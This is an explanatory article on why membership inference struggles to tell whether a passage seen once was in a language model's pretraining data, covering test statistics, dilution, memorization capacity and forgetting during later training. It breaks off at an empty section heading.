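# Why it is hard to detect whether a passage was in a language model's pretraining data when the model saw it only once

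## Detecting a passage as a statistical test

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on an enormous collection of existing writing. Many developers do not publish what their collection contained. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the Llama and Qwen families as examples. Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from the finished model, whether a particular text was in the collection. Texts in the collection are called members, and all others are non-members.

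Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a person's genome was in the underlying database. Shokri and colleagues later applied the idea to image classifiers. Membership is harder to detect in language models. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a detection method, gives the usual explanation that each text leaves only a weak trace because training passes over it only a few times within a massive corpus.

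### What training does with a passage

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anyone who can see these probabilities can run an existing passage through the model and look up the probability of each token in it. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 1 in 20 has a loss of 3.0. The loss of the passage is the average over all its tokens, in nats per token. A small change in loss is close to the proportional change in a typical token's probability, so if a passage's loss falls by 0.02 nats per token, that probability has risen by about 2%, say from 0.50 to 0.51.

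The probabilities come out of a long calculation with the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write the step as

θ ← θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ

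where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss on one example (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and the sum runs over the batch. The learning rate η is a small constant that sets how far the parameters move. A passage enters the model only through its own term in such a sum. After that the next batch arrives, and the parameters move again for other reasons.

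Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training a language model, and the pretraining corpus is the text it runs on. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, about three quarters of it web pages. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 for the smaller model and 0.0006 for the larger. Other corpora are larger, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training run of 20 trillion tokens.

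One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. One occasion on which the model trains on a given text is an exposure, and it's worth keeping the two apart, because a single epoch can contain several exposures to the same text. The Olmo developers first removed duplicates, which cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Then they deliberately put copies of the best material back, up to seven of each document. Their pool of arXiv papers held 21.4 billion tokens and the final corpus has 50.8 billion from that source, so the average paper went in more than twice. All of this happened inside what the report correctly calls one epoch. (The 32-billion-parameter run didn't quite finish even that: the developers stopped it at 5.5 trillion tokens.)

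### Why about one pass

Until about 2019, developers trained language models for many epochs, or passes through the same data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, an early language model from Google. It argues that this wasted money, because computation was expensive and web text was nearly free, so each training step might as well use new text. In one experiment, a model with 45 million parameters trained for either ten epochs on 45 million tokens or one epoch on 450 million, with the same number of steps. The ten-epoch run took 65,000 steps to reach its best loss, and the one-epoch run reached the same loss in 20,000.

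Komatsuzaki also observed that overfitting disappears when a model trains for only one epoch. Overfitting is a gap between the loss on training texts and the loss on new ones, and membership tests rely on that gap. In one-epoch training, every batch is new, so the model can't fit a document's peculiarities through repeated exposure. This training method was chosen to save computation, but it also made detection harder.

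*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which tested membership attacks on pretrained models, described training for roughly one epoch as standard practice. This is only a rule of thumb, and it may be loosening because the supply of good text grows more slowly than the models do. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating data over several epochs still helps, with diminishing returns. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five epochs in runs with little training per parameter, and after about ten in the longest runs. Given these results, a developer short of text has little reason to stop at one pass, so a document's owner can't safely assume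 that the model trained on it only once.

### Who wants to know, and what they can see

Copyright holders are the most visible group. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them over the training itself. In April 2026, the French Senate unanimously adopted a bill that would presume that AI providers had used cultural works (Satellifacts, *PPL IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). A National Assembly committee passed a compromise amendment to the bill on 18 November, but it was not certain that the full chamber would take it up (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). Part of the appeal of a presumption is that an outsider can prove very little about a single work.

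People who run benchmarks worry instead that if the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall of the answers. Privacy auditors ask whether someone can tell from a model that a person's record was in a sensitive dataset, and they count even a few confident identifications as a breach. Wang and colleagues add a newer use, checking a developer's claim that a model has "unlearned" some data.

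The tests a person can run depend on their access to the model. A user of a chat service sees only text. Someone whose programming interface provides token probabilities can compute the loss of any passage, which most published detection methods require. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's internal workings and train it further. The literature calls these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box access, but uses the terms inconsistently. For Wu and Cao, gray-box access means partial knowledge of the training data, while *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) uses the term for methods that rely on the model's predictive statistics. Stating what the tester can see avoids this confusion. The developer has the corpus and can search it for the passage instead of using a statistical test.

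### Membership, extraction and knowledge

Membership inference tests whether a complete candidate text was in the training data. It is easily confused with extraction, which means getting the model to recite the text. In the usual extraction procedure, as Duan and colleagues describe it, the tester prompts the model with the opening of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the real one. Membership inference does not require the model to be able to reproduce even a line of the text.

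If a model recites several pages of a novel word for word, it almost certainly trained on those pages, or on someone else's long quotation of them. If it recites nothing, that is little evidence that it didn't train on the novel, because a text can shift the model's probabilities slightly without the model coming close to reciting it. A lawsuit over training depends on whether the developer used the work. Whether the model itself contains a copy is a separate legal question, and Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. An English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

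A model's knowledge of the facts in a text is even weaker evidence that it was trained on that text. One that can report the result of an election may have learned it from any of thousands of articles. News publishers who sue AI companies face this problem. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that publishers must show either that AI uses their prose, and not just facts, which nobody can copyright, or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism. Membership here concerns the wording of a particular text, though even that is less clear when documents overlap.

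### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

Wang and colleagues describe the standard way to evaluate a membership test. An experimenter who knows the training data flips a fair coin, draws a member on heads and a non-member on tails, and gives the tester the text and some access to the model. The tester computes a membership score, a number meant to be higher for members, and declares the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative loss, so texts that the model predicts easily score high.

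Carlini and colleagues frame detection as a hypothesis test. The same training procedure could produce one group of models with the text in the data and another group without it, and the tester must guess which group a given model came from. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for any fixed rate of false alarms uses the ratio of the model's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Nobody can compute that ratio for a real network, so every practical score is a proxy for it.

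The tester can flag a non-member (a false positive) or fail to flag a member (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and researchers summarise this trade-off in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The curve plots the share of members flagged against the share of non-members flagged, over all thresholds. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of members flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of non-members.

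An attack can have a respectable AUC and a useless detection rate. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about average accuracy by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. Real attacks can also beat chance on average without reliably identifying members. On a standard image classifier, the plain loss score was right 60% of the time when half the images were members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the score should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

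A simple model shows how the two measures relate. Suppose that members' and non-members' scores both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with the same standard deviation. Let the separation s be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's then averages s and has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is positive is

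AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. To flag only 1% of non-members, the threshold has to stand 2.33 standard deviations above their average. From the members' average it is 2.33 − s away, which gives

detection rate at 1% false positives = 1 − Φ(2.33 − s).

A test with an AUC of 0.68 detects only about 5% of members at this threshold, even though the AUC may suggest that it works about two times in three. The first formula gives s ≈ 0.66, which puts the threshold 1.67 standard deviations above the average member's score.

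| AUC | Separation s | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 2% |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% |

Averaging scores over several texts makes detection much easier. If a tester has m independent texts that are either all members or all non-members, averaging their scores keeps the same distance between the two cases but divides the standard deviation by √m, so the separation grows from s to s√m. Twenty-five texts with s = 0.66 give a separation of 3.3, as shown in the last row of the table. A tester can therefore get a clear answer about whether a model trained on a collection even when the test can't settle whether it trained on a single page.

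Real scores follow these formulas only roughly. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted known documents into one stage of a model's training and scored them against a nearly identical model trained without them. Their AUC for single documents was 0.767. For that AUC, the formulas give a separation of 1.03 and a detection rate of 10%, but the measured rate was 3.8%. The gap arose partly because the study used one threshold for every kind of text. Non-members from arXiv scored highest, so they determined the threshold for encyclopedia pages and forum posts as well.

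The √m rule did better. When Banaei and colleagues averaged scores over groups of documents, the AUC rose to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty. Starting from a separation of 1.03, the rule predicts higher values, 0.989 and over 0.999. But the 1.03 was inferred from the single-document AUC by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Dividing the members' average advantage (0.0221 nats per token) by the spread of the non-members' scores (0.0286) gives a separation of 0.77, from which the rule predicts 0.96 and 0.99, close to the measured values. Single scores evidently do not follow a bell curve very well, and averages of ten come closer.

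### When most candidates are innocent

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is strict enough depends on the prevalence, the share of tested texts that were in the training data.

Suppose someone uses the test from the worked case above to screen 10,000 passages, of which 100 are members. It flags 5% of the members, which is 5 passages, and 1% of the 9,900 non-members, which is 99, so 99 of the 104 flagged passages are non-members. Even a test that caught all 100 members at the same false-positive rate would still flag 99 non-members, so only about half of its flags would be correct. If 5,000 of the 10,000 passages were members instead, the original test would flag 250 members and 50 non-members, and five in six flags would be correct.

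Flagging a passage multiplies the odds that it is a member by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 5% over 1%, or 5. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 5 to 99, and even odds become 5 to 1. Banaei and colleagues made the same calculation with their measured detection rate of 3.8%. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would be a member. That share would rise to 17% if 5% of the candidates were members, and to 79% if half were.

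A tester can choose a lower false-positive rate, but has to set the threshold using texts known to be non-members, which may be scarce. In some of the smaller groups that Banaei and colleagues studied, with about a hundred non-members each, one or two texts determined the 1% threshold. Checking a rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of known non-members. The prevalence of members is even harder to estimate, because it changes with every list of candidates and the tester often has no way to learn it. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues prefer to report detection rates at fixed false-positive rates, which don't depend on prevalence.

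## How small a share of the model one passage can claim

The usual explanation for the faint trace is dilution, the idea that each passage gets too small a share of the model to detect. This explanation rests on one well-supported premise and two weaker ones. The well-supported premise is that a model has limited room, since whatever it keeps from trillions of tokens has to fit in a fixed number of parameters. Researchers have measured this limit. The weaker premises are that passages divide the room about equally and that nobody can detect so small a share.

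### The average of many vectors

The simplest case of dilution is a program that only averages. It takes n items, each a list of d numbers, and publishes only the average of the n lists. Across the population, every number has mean 0 and variance 1 and varies independently of the others. A tester who has the average and one candidate item wants to know whether that item was among the n. Homer and colleagues' genomic attack used statistics of this kind, with a person's genetic variants as the list.

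A natural membership score is the inner product of the candidate x with the published average x̄. The tester multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

T = Σ xⱼ x̄ⱼ

For a non-member, each product has a mean of 0. Each number in x̄ has variance 1/n, and so does each product. The score is the sum of d products, so non-members' scores have a mean of 0, a variance of d/n and a standard deviation of √(d/n).

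A member contributed x/n to the average, so its score contains an extra term, the inner product of x with itself divided by n. That inner product is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, which makes the extra term about d/n. The spread hardly changes when n is large. Dividing the shift by the spread gives the separation:

s = (d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n)

With 10,000 items of 100 numbers each, s is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.53, barely better than guessing. With 10,000 numbers per item, s is 1, the AUC is 0.76 and the detection rate at 1% false positives is 9%. With 100,000 numbers per item, the detection rate reaches 80%.

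The item's weight in the average falls as 1/n, but the background noise also falls, as 1/√n, so the separation only halves when the dataset grows fourfold. If the item appears r times, its shift is r times as large while the noise stays about the same, and the separation becomes r√(d/n), as long as r² is small compared with n. A second copy therefore doubles the separation, as would shrinking the dataset to a quarter of its size. Only experiments can show whether a trained network responds to repeats in the same proportion.

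### Unusual items leak more

The formula √(d/n) describes a typical item. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out the same problem for one fixed item, allowing each coordinate its own mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ². They define a leakage score

m = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

and prove that, for large n and d, the best possible test has a separation of √m. The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the item lies from the population's average, with each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation. For a typical item the sum is about d, which brings back √(d/n). An item twice as far out has twice the separation.

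Suppose each coordinate records whether a person carries a genetic variant that one person in ten has. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09. Carrying the variant adds 0.81/0.09 = 9 to the sum, which is 81 times the 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11, added by lacking it. Azize and Basu tested their theory in simulations with 1,000 items of 5,000 yes-or-no values. The easiest item to detect had the less common value in every coordinate, and the hardest had the more common one. For an item drawn at random, m is about 5, and their formula gives a detection rate of 46% at 1% false positives.

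They also considered a tester who holds a slightly wrong version of the item. The separation is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two versions, measured from the population's average and with each coordinate rescaled in the same way. A cosine of 0.9 reduces the separation by a tenth. So a tester with an edited copy of a page can still get a signal, but a non-member that closely resembles a member will score nearly as high as the member.

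### More parameters than documents

Detection is still possible when n is huge, because the separation depends on the ratio of d to n, and a language model has many parameters. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters and 3.87 billion documents, the formula gives a separation of 1.34 and an AUC of 0.83. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the separation is 2.9, enough to detect about 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Cutting the corpus into passages of 500 tokens roughly triples n, which lowers the smaller model's separation to 0.77. Even so, by this formula the size of the corpus would give little protection, and the largest models would be the easiest targets.

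The objection is stronger for a single training step, because the step's sum of gradients is in effect an average like the one in the toy case, with far more coordinates than items. Azize and Basu point this out for a privacy-protecting form of training that adds noise at each step. An auditor who sees every intermediate version of the model faces an averaging problem at each one. Someone who had the parameters from just before and just after a passage's batch would be in a very strong position to detect it.

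Outsiders have much less information than the tester in the toy case. At best they get the final parameters, which come from a long series of training steps in which each gradient depended on all the earlier ones. A tester who uses the loss sees only one number per token instead of the parameters, and that number can leave out most of the information the parameters jointly contain. The toy case also gives the tester the population's mean and variance. The equivalent for a neural network would be knowing where each parameter would have ended up without the passage, and how the parameters vary jointly from one training run to the next.

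### What the tester has to know about the population

How much this knowledge matters is the subject of Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*. Their population follows a multidimensional bell curve, and the program publishes the average plus random noise of size ρ, measured in standard deviations of the data. The noise raises the variance of each published number from 1/n to 1/n + ρ², and the separation for a fully informed tester becomes

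s = √(d / (n + n²ρ²))

Such a tester therefore needs d to be at least on the order of n + n²ρ², a result they credit to Dwork and colleagues. For example, with a million items and noise of 0.01, which is ten times the average's own sampling error, n²ρ² is 100 million. The published list must then have on the order of 100 million numbers, whereas a million would be enough without the noise.

Real testers must learn about the population from reference samples, which are more items from the same source. Haghifam and colleagues prove that a tester who doesn't know how the coordinates vary together also needs on the order of n + n²ρ² reference samples. In the example, that is 100 million, a hundred times the size of the dataset. Extra dimensions don't reduce this requirement, and it applies even to a tester who wants only to flag 51% of members and 49% of non-members. If the noise is so large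 that the published average is about as inaccurate as a single item, the requirement grows to the order of n².

The proof uses data that vary enormously in a set of directions unknown to the tester. The plain inner product adds up all directions, so the high-variance ones obscure the rest. If a hundred such directions dominate, the separation is at most about √(100/n), however many coordinates there are. A tester who knows these directions can give them less weight, but a tester with fewer reference samples than there are high-variance directions can't find them all. A tester who knows how the coordinates vary together but doesn't know the mean needs far fewer samples, only the smaller of n and 1/ρ², which here is 10,000.

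This theorem is a worst-case result about averages. It rules out a single method that works for every such population and every program of this accuracy, but a particular population may well be easier. Although dilution makes detection harder, Haghifam and colleagues conclude that audits based on existing attacks may understate what a better-informed attacker could do, because those attacks use about n reference samples and only to set the threshold. For a language model, though, even n reference samples would amount to a second pretraining corpus.

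### Limits on every possible attack

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, looked for limits that don't depend on the attack. They define a quantity Δ, between 0 and 1, which measures how different the finished parameters paired with a random training item look from the same parameters paired with a fresh item. If half the candidates are members, the best possible attack is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Δ describes a training procedure and a population, not one finished model. For a single known dataset the question would be trivial, since an attack could contain a list of the members.

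Aubinais and colleagues show that when the parameters are a function of averages with a fixed number of coordinates, Δ falls at least as fast as 1/√n, in line with the toy case. They also show that when a procedure for regression on continuous outcomes overfits, driving its training loss towards zero, a simple loss threshold can identify members almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression can behave either way. With more input dimensions than data points, the fit is exact and every member can be identified, but Δ falls towards zero as the data outgrow the dimensions. A language model trained for about one epoch is far from fitting its training data exactly.

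They also have a bound that covers any training procedure at all, if the items come from a fixed list of possibilities with probabilities pₖ:

Δ ≤ C / (2√n), where C = Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

With 100 equally likely items and a dataset of 10,000, C is about 10 and Δ is at most 0.05, so no attack can be right more than 52.5% of the time. Because tokens come from a finite vocabulary, the number of possible 500-token passages is also finite, but it is so large that C pushes the bound above 1, where it rules out nothing. The bound is useful only when a dataset contains most of the possible items many times over, which might be true of stock phrases but not of whole pages of prose.

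### A budget in bits

Another way to quantify dilution is to measure how much a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide the information in a model into generalization, which is about the process that produces the data (such as the grammar of English), and unintended memorization, which is about the particular dataset. They measure both by compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, and the memorized part is how many fewer bits this takes than the best code available to someone who knows the process but never saw the dataset.

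Nobody knows the most compact encoding of English, so Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random tokens, which have no patterns to generalize from. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method with sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can predict a sequence better than chance only if it has stored something about it. As the dataset grows, the total stored rises and then levels off at the model's capacity, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. A model can't memorize more than this in total, however large its corpus.

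Tan and colleagues got 3.95 bits per parameter from a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps, and 3.04 after 16,000. Other experiments give lower figures:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that had to memorize random labels.
- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit with random sequences, some of which came up far more often than others.
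- *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and only 1 bit after 100.

A model sees many of its pretraining texts only once, so 3.6 bits is better read as an upper limit on how much pretraining text the model retains than as the actual amount.

Even at that ceiling, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold only 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.0019 bits per token, or about one bit for a 500-token passage. Encoding the whole passage, at a loss of 2 nats per token, would take more than 1,400 bits. One bit doubles the passage's probability, but across 500 tokens it raises a typical token's probability by only 0.14%, for example from 0.5 to 0.5007.

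### What a single bit allows

A model with only one bit of capacity per passage can't, on average, recite passages that take 1,400 bits each. This limit doesn't rule out detecting membership, because whether a passage was in the training data is a yes-or-no question, and the answer needs only one bit.

Aubinais and colleagues show that if the finished parameters carry I nats of information about a passage, then Δ is at most √(I/2) when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. For independent passages, these amounts of information can't add up to more than the model's capacity, so the parameters carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, about the average passage. That limits Δ to 0.59, which would allow an attack to be right 79% of the time. They warn that the inequality is usually loose, so the true maximum may be much lower.

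In the averaging example, we can calculate without a loose inequality that the published average carries about d/(2n) nats about each item. Over all n items this adds up to d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per published number, however large n is. So the average also has a fixed capacity, which it divides evenly among the items. Yet a tester who knows the population can do a good deal with one bit per item, which corresponds to d/n = 1.39, a separation of 1.18 and an AUC of 0.80. Limited capacity therefore can't explain failed detection by itself. The explanation also has to include what the tester doesn't know and how little of the information shows up in the loss.

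Passages also take up unequal shares of a model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized texts with rare words the most, as one would expect from Azize and Basu's formula. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, on 2,000 simple additions. It stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, or a tenth of a bit each. In a separate task, they planted random eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits each. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits about a number that appeared in just one training record. It stored less about each addition because the model could largely work out the sums without memorizing them, whereas a random number can only be memorized.

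How much a model retains from one exposure can also change during training. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, and partway through replaced them all with new ones. The models learned the new set much faster than the old. After seeing the new sequences once, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could predict 90% of the bits in some of them. This shows that one exposure can leave a lasting and detailed trace, but it is weak evidence of how fast a language model memorizes prose, because these models saw only random sequences and trained at a higher learning rate than Olmo 3.

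Training on a passage can lower its loss by more than the number of bits the model stores about it. Tan and colleagues' small base model, which had trained on Wikipedia text, needed an average of 1,165 bits to encode random sequences that contain only 704. An adapter had to remove the extra 461 bits from a sequence before any further reduction counted as storage, but a loss test would have registered the improvement from the start. The same can happen with English text, because language models encode it less efficiently than the best possible code, which is unknown. This may partly explain why Banaei and colleagues could measure an average advantage of 0.0221 nats per token, or 16 bits over 500 tokens.

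### A scaling law for membership

Morris and colleagues also tested membership directly. They trained small models on natural text in sequences of 64 tokens, classified sequences by a threshold on the loss, and fitted a curve to the results. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of members caught. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 when half the candidates are members, and a perfect test scores 1. The curve is

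F1 = ½ · (1 + 1.34 · σ(−0.034 · (x − 33.14)))

where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

Morris and colleagues (2025) define x as the model's capacity divided by the size of the dataset, but that ratio must be upside down. Because the constant in front of x is negative, their definition would make membership harder to detect as the model grew relative to its data, and their experiments showed the opposite. The constants reproduce the paper's table of predictions if x is the number of training sequences per thousand parameters. The first three rows below are settings they tested, and the other two extend the curve.

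| Sequences per thousand parameters (x) | Tokens per parameter | F1 from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.950 |
| 49 | 3.2 | 0.745 |
| 110 | 7.0 | 0.546 |
| 156 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 29,300 | 1,875 | 0.50 |

They tested the predictions on two GPT-2-sized models, with about 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At both ends of the curve, the observed scores were within about three points of the predictions. In the middle, where the predicted score was about 0.75, the larger model scored 4 points lower and the smaller 9 points lower. The curve's general shape held beyond the model sizes used to fit it, though scores seem to drop somewhat earlier than predicted.

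The last row is the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, whose ratio of tokens to parameters is some 270 times the largest they tested. There the fitted curve differs from 0.5 only after more than 400 decimal places, which reflects the choice of an S-shaped function more than anything about language models. Under the square-root rule from the averaging example, the score would decline far more slowly. A score of 0.546 corresponds to a separation of about 0.23, and 270 times as much data per parameter would cut that to 0.014. Testing a single sequence would still be hopeless, because the AUC would be only 0.504. But if the square-root rule held, a tester could average about 54,000 independent sequences, some 3.5 million tokens, and get a clear answer about the whole set. Under the fitted curve, no realistic collection would be large enough. Experiments at seven tokens per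 parameter aren't enough to determine which of the two is right.

The law also describes only one attack on one kind of target. A loss threshold doesn't adjust for how hard a text is to predict, and a test that did might detect more members. The scores are averages, so they hide the texts with rare words that the models memorized best. Most documents are much longer than 64 tokens and offer more evidence. For these reasons, the law probably understates what a tester could detect. On the other hand, the small models went over their data many times, so they saw each member far more often than a large model sees a page it reads once.

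## One pass, later training and repeated exposure

A page that a large model sees once contributes to a single gradient step, and the model may then train on other text for hundreds of thousands of steps. How much of the page's effect remains depends on the learning rate at that step, the later training, and whether the page really appeared only once.

### How later steps overwrite an update

Suppose a batch contains only the passage. The step moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ, and to a first approximation the passage's loss falls by

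η · ‖∇ℓ‖²

which is the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Doubling the learning rate doubles the drop.

Many later steps will lower the passage's loss further, simply because the model keeps getting better at English. That improvement would have happened without the passage, so it says nothing about membership. The trace is the difference between the model and an imaginary twin that trained on the same batches in the same order, minus the passage. Right after the passage's step, the two sets of parameters differ by η∇ℓ. Both models then continue on identical batches, but from slightly different positions, so their gradients differ slightly too. Let h be the curvature of a later batch's loss in some direction, meaning how fast its slope changes as the parameters move that way. A plain gradient step multiplies the gap between the twins in that direction by

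1 − ηh

The gap closes quickly in parameter directions that later text strongly constrains, where h is large, but it can last for the rest of the run in directions that later text barely affects, where h is near zero. Ordinary prose should therefore lose its trace faster than a random serial number, whose gradient points in directions that few other texts' gradients share.

Most training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each step. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, worked out the consequence for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. The final parameters are a weighted sum of the initial parameters and all the updates, and each update has the weight

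w = Π (1 − ηᵢλ)

where the product runs over all later steps i. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update loses half its weight in about 23,000 steps and 95% in 100,000. By this calculation, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end for OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. The same was true of the first 10% for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

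Bordt and colleagues call this estimate heuristic. In their experiments, the model forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict, and it also forgot without weight decay, which fits the curvature argument. But even an update that has vanished from the sum changed the weights from which every later update started.

The learning rate when the model sees a passage sets the initial size of the trace, and later learning rates affect how fast it shrinks. Developers usually lower the rate over a run, so an early passage leaves a large trace that fades for a long time, while a late one leaves a small trace that mostly survives. Banaei and colleagues observed both effects in the documents they inserted. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, had found a similar pattern in an image classifier whose learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch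 60. The classifier forgot examples inserted just before the drop much more slowly than examples inserted just after.

### What forgetting means

Jagielski and colleagues count an example as forgotten if, some number of steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as chance.

They tested this on a 110-million-parameter language model trained for one epoch on a deduplicated version of C4, a web corpus. Partway through training, they inserted one batch of canaries, which were planted sequences of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. They then ranked each canary's loss among the losses of other possible canaries. A canary in the middle of the ranking scores 1, and the score rises by 1 each time the rank halves. The score reached about 2 after the insertion, which corresponds to the top quarter, and returned to 1 within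 10,000 steps. Canaries with more copies started with higher scores and took longer to fade. In the image classifier, hard-to-learn examples also faded more slowly than easy ones.

In a further experiment, the tester knew the whole training set and the order of the batches, and could re-run the training with and without the example. Against a small image classifier, this tester was still right 97% of the time after 95 epochs. The evidence had survived the later training but was mixed with the effects of other batches, which an ordinary tester doesn't know.

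Jagielski and colleagues also proved a version of this for a program that learns an average by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same point, take one step on opposite items, v and −v, and then continue on k random items. Their bound implies a separation between the two runs of at most

2√(M/k)

where M is the squared Mahalanobis distance, the measure of unusualness from the averaging example. Four times as many later steps halve this limit, and an item twice as far from the average has twice the limit.

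### Checkpoints of a real model

Duan and colleagues looked for these effects in Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its developer, EleutherAI, published the training data, the order in which the models saw it, and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They tested models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a mixture of web pages, papers, code and other sources. For each checkpoint, they drew 1,000 members from the preceding 100 training steps and compared them with a fixed set of 1,000 non-members, cutting every text to at most 200 words.

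Detection began near chance, rose steeply within a few thousand steps, and then declined slowly until the end of the first epoch. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the members were always recent. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model overfits less as it trains on more data. The largest model had trained on about 10 billion tokens after 5,000 steps, less than one per parameter, and on 208 billion by the end of the epoch, or 17 per parameter. A falling learning rate would also have made detection decline, because later members get smaller updates, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

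The model with 2.8 billion parameters didn't fit the pattern and stayed near chance throughout. A likely reason is that it had trained on the original Pile, not the deduplicated version named in its documentation. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. If so, many of its supposedly recent members were texts that it had seen much earlier or not yet seen.

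Duan and colleagues took a model at the end of its first epoch and compared how well they could detect members it had seen at different points in training. The most recently seen members were slightly easier to detect, and detection levelled off for older ones.

Duan and colleagues also compared models trained for different numbers of epochs. Each model had 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 55 billion tokens of C4 in total, over 1 to 14 epochs. Detection improved roughly linearly with the number of epochs. But because the total was fixed, the 14-epoch model saw only about 4 billion different tokens, so this comparison combines the effect of more exposures with that of a smaller dataset. In another model, SILO, the total amount of training grew with the number of epochs. Detection of Hacker News discussions rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and detection of mathematics problems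 fell. They had no firm explanation for these results, but the number of epochs alone clearly doesn't determine how detectable a text is.

### Benchmark questions that stop helping

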